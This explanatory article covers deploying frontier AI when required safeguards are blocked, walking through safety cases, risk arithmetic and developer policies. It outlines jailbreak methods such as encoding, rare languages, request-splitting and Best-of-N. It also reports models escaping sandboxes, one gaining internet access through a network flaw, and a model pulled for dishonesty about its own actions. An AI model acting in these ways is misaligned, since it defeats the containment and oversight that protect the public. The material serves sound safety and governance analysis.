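# Deploying AI systems when required safeguards may not be permitted

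## What does it mean for deployment to depend on permitted safeguards?

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Before it offers a new model to anyone, it must judge how much harm the model could do and whether its safeguards reduce that harm to an acceptable level. Often it concludes that the model is safe to release as long as certain safeguards are in place. Sometimes it then finds that it is not permitted to use one of them, because a law forbids it, customers refuse it or a government wants it removed. The developer must then decide whether it can still release the model.

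Deployment means making a system available to particular users for particular uses, inside or outside the company. One model can have many deployments. The developer may offer it in a public chat application, sell access to firms that build it into their own software, or give it only to its own engineers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make those decisions than about public releases. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Because the users and the protections that will work differ between deployments, a developer can call a model safe in one deployment and unsafe in another without contradiction.

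### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. The most familiar is the trained refusal, where the developer uses examples and feedback to train the model to decline requests such as help with a weapon. Refusals stop casual misuse, but determined users get round them with "jailbreaks", such as putting the request in code or a rarely used language, or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one initiative collected over 60,000 successful jailbreaks of leading models.

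A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks users' messages and the main model's answers and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Filters work well against both accidents and misuse, though they use computing power and some attacks still get past them.

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that a filter misses when it looks at one exchange at a time. The developer stores logs of prompts and answers and searches them for patterns across days and accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "Best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. The campaign shows up only when somebody looks at the prompts together. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects and escalates, so it lowers risk only if an alarm leads someone to suspend an account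 or withdraw access in time.

Other safeguards control who can use the model and for what purposes. Identity checks let a developer limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users. Contracts can prohibit certain uses, which helps to the extent that the developer can detect and act on breaches. Securing the weights protects the other safeguards, because a thief with the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without filters or monitoring. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up those controls by choice.

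No single safeguard is reliable, so developers use several together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says its members test safeguards individually and then in combination, because safeguards that work alone can fail together. They are trying to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

### Need, effectiveness and permission

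One can ask whether a deployment needs a safeguard, whether the safeguard works, and whether the developer may use it. A risk assessment or a law determines need. Tests and attacks by hired "red teams" give evidence about effectiveness. Statutes, contracts and government demands determine permission, but they don't change the danger the safeguard was meant to address. A developer that is asked whether its system is safe therefore doesn't answer the question by saying it was not allowed to do more.

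A safeguard is blocked when it works technically but the developer is not permitted to use it, or would lose its customers by using it. Sometimes the law blocks a safeguard. The surest way to learn whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children is to try to make it do so before release, but UK law made creating or possessing such images a crime. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that criminal liability kept developers from running this test. An amendment the government announced in November 2025 would let "authorised testers" examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

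Commercial blocks come from buyers. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of stored logs from organisations using its most capable models. No law prevented this, but many business customers had bought access on terms of zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs after processing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledged that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the new requirement difficult. Some of these customers handle privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports and are bound by rules that limit who may see them, so the obstacle is partly legal for them. For the developer it is still commercial, since it could keep the logs and lose the sale.

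A political block arises when a government uses its purchasing power or authority to get a safeguard removed, as when the US Department of Defense rejected restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep on military use of its models. A developer can lobby to change a statute or redesign a product for a reluctant bank, but it has fewer options when a government objects to the restriction itself.

A blocked safeguard differs from one that nobody knows how to build. Developers would like an open-weight model whose protections survive tampering, and researchers have tried to get there by making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but so far others have been able to undo the result. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considers the more extreme case of a system with the potential to cause human extinction, and suggests that adequate protection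 might have to wait for major advances in basic science. Permission would not help in such a case because the safeguard does not exist. The people a safeguard would have protected are equally exposed when it is blocked, but the engineering is already done, and a new law, a new contract or a ministry's change of mind could make it available overnight.

### Where "if-then" commitments come from

In frontier AI, the idea that a missing safeguard should delay deployment goes back to autumn 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been urging developers to state which abilities they could handle with their current protections, and at what point they would have to stop. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy on 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable part was its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever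 ability outran its safety procedures. A month later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked companies for "if-then" commitments, which are specific safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous abilities in their systems. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) spells out the form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In its worked example, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious person with a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed up to a version of this. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul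 Summit 2024* (2024) rule out deployment "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Read literally, "cannot be applied" covers a safeguard that a law forbids as well as one that does not exist, although METR's phrase, a halt "until protective measures improve", suggests that its staff were thinking of technical shortfalls.

### The deployment rule

With permission made explicit, the commitment becomes a rule that fits on one line. For a deployment d, let P be the set of safeguards that the developer may use, and F the set of safeguards that work. Let R(d, S) be the residual risk of the deployment when the developer puts a set of safeguards S in place, and let T be the tolerance, the most risk that the developer or the law accepts. Then:

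Deploy d only if there is some S ⊆ P ∩ F such that R(d, S) ≤ T.

Deployment requires at least one combination of safeguards that brings the risk within tolerance, made up only of safeguards that work and that the developer is permitted to use. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a developer can meet it and still have good reasons to hold a model back.

Suppose a court or a customer removes one safeguard from the permitted set P. The developer then has fewer combinations to choose from, so the lowest risk it can reach either stays the same or rises. The tolerance T doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on P. T describes how much harm is acceptable, and forbidding a safeguard doesn't make the harm it would have prevented more acceptable.

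One might object that T is not a constant of nature. Developers choose it, laws revise it, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advises companies to take a model's potential benefits into account when they assess its risks. All true, and a developer might have good grounds to accept more risk from a system that speeds up medical research than from one that writes advertisements. But those grounds have to do with benefit and harm, and they were available before the block. A developer that discovers them in the week it loses a safeguard has probably just lowered its standard. (Whether rivals' products count as such a ground is a harder dispute, and turns on whether T should limit the whole risk of a deployment or only what it adds to the risk that exists anyway.)

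Under this rule, whether a safeguard is required also depends on which others are available. A safeguard is required if the deployment would exceed the accepted risk without it. If either of two safeguards would be enough, neither is required, but if one is blocked, the other becomes required. An unavailable safeguard therefore doesn't necessarily rule out deployment. The developer first has to find out whether another set S, drawn from the remaining safeguards, also keeps the risk under T.

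P depends on the deployment, too. A developer may be allowed to log consumers' conversations but not a bank's, or may face a prohibition in one country but not in another. P can also change after release. If permission lapses while the system is in use, the developer has to run the test again. If no remaining set passes, the options that regulators and researchers have settled on, according to Ziosi and colleagues, are to add further safeguards, halt the deployment, or recall the model.

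In practice, nobody computes R(d, S) precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that frontier companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk limit of the kind found in aviation or nuclear power. Companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. A company may also set a different T for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and there is no settled way to add such different harms together. Because risk estimates are rough, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a safety margin between R and T, to allow for faulty tests and for safeguards that attackers defeat. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. The omission matters more when a developer uses substitute safeguards, because it usually has less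 experience of how they fail.

### A running example

Suppose a model could help a novice carry out a dangerous task, such as making a chemical weapon. Its developer wants to sell access online to individuals and businesses, and has three safeguards ready: trained refusals, a filter on inputs and outputs, and monitoring based on 30 days of stored logs.

Refusals, the filter and monitoring each catch a different sort of attempt. If someone asks outright, the model refuses. Someone with a jailbreak may get past the refusal but still be blocked by the filter, which does not depend on the model refusing. A more patient user splits the task into twenty innocent questions about glassware, solvents and ventilation, and spreads them over a week and several accounts. Each question gives the model and the filter little reason to block it, and only monitoring can link the questions together.

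Suppose the developer estimates that residual risk is within tolerance with all three safeguards but above it with only refusals and the filter. (In a proper safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, the developer would put numbers on each layer.) Log-based monitoring is then a required safeguard. If the business customers insist on zero data retention, P ∩ F for them shrinks to refusals and the filter, no combination of which brings the risk under T, so the rule forbids the sale as planned. The rule still allows sales to customers who accept logging, since that is a different deployment with a different P.

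The developer can also look for another safeguard, such as leaving the logs with the customer and having software search them there. Anthropic did this after its customers objected, and opened a public beta of the system in November 2026. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and automated scans look for signs of attack. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert when a scan finds something, but Anthropic cannot open the related data and the customer decides how to respond.

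Whether such a substitute would bring the hypothetical model back within tolerance depends largely on the customer. If a criminal has stolen a large bank's credentials, the bank wants to know and has staff to respond, so customer-held logs might protect almost as well as logs held by the developer. If the customer is a two-person company set up to make the weapon, the detailed alert goes to the people it is about, and the developer learns only that something set off the scan. A developer could reasonably accept the substitute for the bank but refuse the small company or ask it to pass an identity check first.

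## How does a safety case change when a safeguard is removed?

A developer's safety case is the argument that connects each safeguard to the harm it is meant to prevent, which lets the developer see what else fails if one is removed. The developer needs this argument before deciding whether customer-held logs are good enough for the bank, or whether the model could do without logs. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which Google DeepMind adopts in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limits a safety case's claim to safety "for a given application in a given environment".

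*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, firms had traditionally shown that their products were safe by following a set of design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

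### How a safety case is built

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objective is the level of safety the case must show. In their sketch of a case for a chatbot, the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the system meets the objective. The evidence (test results, expert opinion, red-team reports) supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy.

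The scope of a safety case sets out the conditions under which its argument holds, including the safeguards. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the chatbot, and an AI monitor flags suspected violations to a member of staff. If the developer turns the monitor off, the safety case no longer describes the system it is running. Some assumptions in the scope can also expire. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and if the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

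A safety case does not need safeguards if the model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. The developer can show this by testing the model's abilities, and researchers call this kind of case an inability argument. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the safety case has to rest on the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' frontier safety policies commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

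Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument of this kind for a hypothetical AI assistant. Simplified, its main claims are:

- C0: the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold.
- C1: the only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- C2: if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
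- C3: the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is deployed.

C0 is the top claim, and the others support it. Suppose a court forbids one of the safeguards. C1 still holds, because it concerns what the model can do and who might exploit it. C2 may well hold too, since it only describes what happens if the safeguards stay. But C3 is now false, so C2 no longer applies to the system the developer is running. C0 might still be true, but the safety case no longer supports it. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, that is enough to stop the deployment.

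Clymer and colleagues support C3 with the developer's own procedures and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement is the weak point when safeguards can be blocked, because a legislature and a bank that insists on zero data retention are each motivated and able to remove one.

The developer's analysis of how a novice might cause harm still holds, and it can reuse its collection of harmful test requests. But its test results no longer apply to the product, because the red team attacked a system with all the safeguards on. The developer has to run those tests again without the blocked safeguard, and then either show that the remaining safeguards are enough or narrow the scope until they are.

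### From assumption to deployment condition

In the running example, the developer's case for selling the chemistry-capable model assumes that the developer keeps and reviews logs. This depends on three conditions, each of which can fail separately. The logs have to cover all traffic, including traffic from new customers. Software has to search the logs, and staff have to act on an alarm before the user has finished.

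Each of these is a deployment condition, a fact that must stay true for the system to remain deployed. To apply each condition, the developer needs a way to measure it, a limit, and a response chosen in advance. For the review of logs, the developer could measure the share of planted test attacks that the monitoring team catches. If the share falls below the limit, the developer restricts access until it can fix the fault, or withdraws the model if it can't.

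Permission to keep logs is also a deployment condition, but engineers are badly placed to monitor it. They can see on their dashboards that a log server has stopped, but not that a regulator has reinterpreted a privacy statute or that a salesperson has signed a contract promising zero data retention. Someone in the legal or sales department has to be responsible for reporting such changes to the people who can withdraw the model.

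Official guidance already covers much of this routine. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. None of these steps includes checking whether the developer will be permitted to use the listed safeguards, but developers could easily add this check when they draw up the list.

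The institute also distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, safeguards that keep dangerous people away from the system, and "maintenance" safeguards that keep the others effective over time. Stored logs help with maintenance, because the developer can use them to see which new jailbreaks are getting through. Without them the filter may gradually become less effective, and a test on the day the logs stopped wouldn't detect that decline.

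### The running example in numbers

Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get the model's help with the dangerous task, and that the developer will tolerate 8 successes. (A success means that the user gets the help, which is still some way from a finished weapon.) The refusals let 20% of the attempts through, leaving 200. The filter misses 10% of those, leaving 20. Monitoring misses 25% of the 20, so 5 succeed, and the developer can deploy:

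1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 5

If the developer is not allowed to keep logs, the last factor no longer applies and all 20 succeed, which is two and a half times the tolerance, even though the refusals and the filter work as well as before.

Suppose the developer then restricts the model to vetted users, which cuts attempts to 100. The refusals let 20 through, and the filter misses 2 of those. Two successes are within the tolerance of 8, so the developer can deploy without any logs. This assumes that vetted users' attempts are no more skilful than those the vetting kept out. That might be wrong, because someone who has faked credentials to get access has already shown some determination.

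The same arithmetic gives the limits for the deployment conditions. With logs and open access, 20 attempts a year reach the monitoring stage, so monitoring can miss up to 40% of them before successes exceed 8. A developer whose catch rate on planted attacks slips from 75% towards 60% therefore knows it is close to having to act. For the vetted version without logs, the limit is 400 attempts a year, so the deployment would still pass if there were four times as many attempts after vetting as the developer hoped.

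If the logs stopped partway through a year, the developer could carry on for 73 days, a fifth of the year, before the outage brought the year's total to the tolerated 8 successes. This is because successes run at a rate of 20 a year during the outage instead of 5. If attackers notice and double their attempts while the logs are off, it takes only 31 days. A stricter developer would treat the tolerance as a rate and act on the first day. Even if the tolerance is treated as a yearly total, waiting only makes sense if the logs are coming back. If a court has forbidden them for good, a developer that waits 73 days has used up its year's tolerance and still has no acceptable way to continue.

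### Safeguards that fail together

The calculation multiplies one miss rate by another, which is valid only if each rate describes the attempts that actually reach that safeguard. A developer can easily get this wrong by testing the filter on its own. Suppose the filter misses 100 of 1,000 serious attempts in such a test, or 10%. That rate may not hold for the 200 attempts that get past the main model's refusals. If the developer trained the filter and the main model on similar examples, attempts that get past one may tend to get past the other. The filter might miss 80 of those 200 attempts, or 40%, and only 20 of the 800 that the main model would have refused anyway.

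In that case the filter still misses 100 attempts out of 1,000, so its test score is the same. But it misses 40% of the attempts that matter, and 80 of them reach the monitoring stage. Monitoring misses a quarter of those, so 20 succeed even with every safeguard in place. The developer had expected that many successes without logs, and the deployment was never within tolerance, although it had looked comfortably safe.

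If the developer knows only that the refusals miss 20% of attempts and the filter misses 10%, anywhere from 0 to 100 of the 1,000 attempts could get past both. The developer can narrow this range by testing the filter on attempts that have already got past the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that separate tests are still useful for finding a weak component.

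Here are the variants side by side, with a tolerance of 8 throughout.

| Deployment | Attempts | Past refusals | Past filter | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, logs | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Open access, no logs | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Vetted users, no logs | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Open access, logs, correlated failures | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Vetted users, no logs, correlated failures | 100 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

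The last row matters most for a developer that wants to replace its logs with vetting. If the filter and the refusals fail together, vetting brings the risk exactly to the limit, with no margin for error. A developer that loses monitoring may also lose its most independent safeguard. Monitoring considers exchanges together, so it has a better chance than a second filter of catching what the refusals and the first filter both missed.

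### How researchers estimate the risk

The figures in the running example are invented. Clymer and colleagues, from several research groups including the AI Security Institute, describe how a developer could get real ones. The developer's safeguards are refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans with reports to the police in serious cases, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates to fix new weaknesses.

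The developer first collects harmful requests representative of the pathway it is worried about. A paid red team then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give), and the developer records how much time each tester needed. Testers keep their accounts throughout this exercise, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. It bases the penalty on a second exercise, which measures how long people need to get round the identity checks.

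The result is a curve that relates time spent evading safeguards to harmful requests fulfilled. An "uplift model" then converts it into an estimate of harm. If a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t, then the annual risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

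The developer computes R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice would send Q hazardous requests a day to an unprotected model, then r requests take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards for those r requests adds a delay E(r), so:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose a novice would have a 10% chance of success after 100 requests, sent at five a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 20 days. If safeguards add 60 days, the same 10% chance takes 80 days, and fewer people are willing to spend that long. Safeguards here reduce risk by taking up so much time that some people give up, whereas the running example treats each safeguard as a barrier that either stops an attempt or doesn't.

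Because the developer measures the bans separately, it can estimate fairly directly what it would lose without them. If they account for 35 of the 60 days, the novice would need 45 days instead of 80. The effect of losing stored logs would be harder to isolate. In the published design, the filters record each incident, and the developer bans users with repeated incidents on record and adds jailbreaks the filters identify to the training data for the next update. A strict no-retention rule could therefore weaken the bans, the police reports and the updates together, even though it formally removes only one safeguard.

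Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any question as if it had no protection. With their example settings, annualised risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. They therefore judge that a one-month deadline for repairing the safeguards or restricting access is short enough. This conclusion depends on the kind of harm, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a well-publicised one could well change it.

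The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains why a developer would model how a safeguard's evaluation score relates to harm. Researchers could already measure how hard a safeguard was to beat, but developers could not easily say what score was good enough for a given deployment. With such a model, a developer can set a threshold beforehand and use it to make decisions about deployment and access.

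### OpenAI's move to safety cases

OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026, after its models had got past the barriers meant to contain them. Until then it had used a simpler review, described in its frontier safety policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). One report assessed whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and another covered the design and testing of its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed both reports, assessed the residual risk and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

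The month before, sandboxing had failed to contain OpenAI's models in what The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face hack. (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also introduced a new rule, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When monitoring suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

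The rule governs training and testing, but it has everything a deployment condition needs. Like a safety case, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, since an unexplained alarm is enough to stop the work. It is also expensive, because monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

On 20 September another barrier failed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training got limited internet access through a network configuration flaw, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges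 that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines call for tamper-proof records of AI agents' actions and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also call for recorded dissents, an account of the residual risk, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Those guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required safety reviews before a model moved from research to employee use and again before public release. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's reliability and system-level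 controls after release.

OpenAI says it uses several layers of safeguards to depend less on any single one. That is sensible, but the developer in the running example has three layers and still needs its logs.

### Objections to safety cases

Many claims in a safety case have no number attached, and the numbers that do appear may be guesses. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises the first company policies for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification and for relying on red-teaming despite its basic limitations. The example misuse case has a similar weakness, because the evidence at several important points, including the claim that the uplift model's assumptions are conservative, is simply "expert assessment". Scenarios that nobody has considered are another problem. Ziosi and colleagues find that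 most organisations don't systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems. A filter's miss rate on the scenarios in the test set is weak evidence of its miss rate on others.

Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn against dealing with the uncertainty by making worst-case assumptions everywhere, since a model that constantly raises false alarms would burden companies for no reason.

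Estimating how much the risk rises when a safeguard is blocked takes fewer guesses than estimating the total risk. Nobody really knows whether people will make 100 or 1,000 serious attempts a year. But if monitoring misses a quarter of the attempts that reach it, removing it quadruples the number that succeed, regardless of how many attempts there are or how good the model's refusals are. A developer can't tell from this whether the resulting risk is within tolerance, but it should find it hard to claim that nothing important has changed.

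A more damaging charge is that companies will write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers could fall into it. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge older criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. They also admit that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

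Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies to safety cases done badly, because a proper one brings together evidence about risks from the whole of development. This is a fair description of good practice, but a company under commercial pressure may not follow it. Independent review, which Buhl and colleagues recommend, is a better protection, and so is a record of releases that the process has stopped. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, particularly on honesty about its own actions. The decision is evidence that poor test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it isn't yet evidence about safety cases, since the company was still working out its framework for them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the decision, Zvi judges that OpenAI's guidelines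 would be a great improvement if the company fully implemented them, but would still not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The temptation to overestimate a substitute is strongest just after a developer has lost a safeguard, when it has a product, customers and a gap in its safety case. In the running example, a substitute that misses 40% of what reaches it is just good enough, but 45% is too much. Estimates made under this pressure will probably tend to come out at 40% or below. The developer can guard against this by deciding what miss rate it will accept and how to measure it before any safeguard is blocked, and by having people who don't stand to gain from the sale test the substitute.

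Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for beginning too late. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. AI researchers have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to deploy. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, does discuss earlier stages, but Feakins and colleagues object that it splits the argument into separate parts, such as a safety case for pretraining alone, even though decisions at one stage affect all the others.

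The criticism is weaker for what happens after release, because Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process, and the developer they describe keeps its red team working for as long as the assistant is available. The criticism seems right about what happens before release. A developer that first asks which safeguards will be allowed when the model is finished can only add safeguards around it or restrict who uses it. If it had asked two years earlier what its customers and the law were likely to allow, it could have changed the model itself, for instance by altering the training to limit what the model can do with chemical weapons. It would then have needed the logs less, and the bank would have had no reason to object to the change in training.

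## What do company policies and laws say when a required safeguard is missing?

When a developer can't use a required safeguard, it must consult its own frontier safety policy and, increasingly, the law. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published policies under which they would hold back a model whose risk they couldn't reduce far enough. Anthropic promised the same in 2023, with some exceptions, but dropped the general promise in February 2026. None of these companies has a special rule for safeguards that work but aren't permitted, so under their policies a blocked safeguard counts as missing. The American state laws mostly require developers to follow their published policies. The EU's code of practice goes further and rules out releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable.

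### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to hold back unsafe models lasted nearly two and a half years, though it always had exceptions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the protections of the next level. The first version let Anthropic loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic changed the details several times, and in October 2024 it replaced lists of specific controls with descriptions of what the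 controls had to achieve. The basic rule remained until version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, attributes its rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

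For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to have regardless of what other companies do. It also describes the standard it thinks the whole industry should meet to keep catastrophic risk low, but says it can't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

The gap between Anthropic's plans and the industry standard widens as models get more dangerous. The chemistry-capable model in the running example would probably fall under the threshold for AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls, red-teaming and rewards for reported jailbreaks, and expects to meet the industry standard as well. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new weapon, the standard would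 probably require security at about SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, while Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic lists projects such as logging and analysing all critical development work, but does not guarantee how safe the result would be.

If Anthropic were the developer in the running example and could no longer keep logs, it would need a substitute of the same strength, because at that threshold it has promised to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". Elsewhere, the main consequence of losing a safeguard is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. It must then keep to that description or report any departures, and it should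 make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. A blocked safeguard could therefore lead to a published explanation without a pause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case, with numbered claims such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so outsiders can at least work out which claim a missing safeguard would undermine.

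Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and the deployment plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve it too. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so Anthropic has a chance to notice a clause that would block a safeguard before signing.

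Anthropic can still pause when it sees fit, and a short list of commitments related to competitors would require it to delay in some circumstances. In late 2026, it postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January to improve its alignment standards and its protection of model weights, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this a precaution and said that no safety incident had prompted it. A company can evidently pause without a binding rule, but its customers and the public can't rely on it to do so.

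*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

 

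Outsiders had a simple way to check whether Anthropic was keeping its 2023 promise, because selling a model without adequate safeguards was a breach unless Anthropic had invoked one of the exceptions. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could sell the same model and still comply if it reported the risk and gave its reasons.

Anthropic has also kept adjusting the thresholds. Since July 2026, the threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research is met only if overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as before. If AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold would not be met, however much work the tools were doing.

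The new policy also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic describes as targets and not hard commitments. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met one goal by finishing an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Two months later, it began to require 30 days of logs. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks and comparing it with its paid outside testers.

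### OpenAI's thresholds and its clause about rivals

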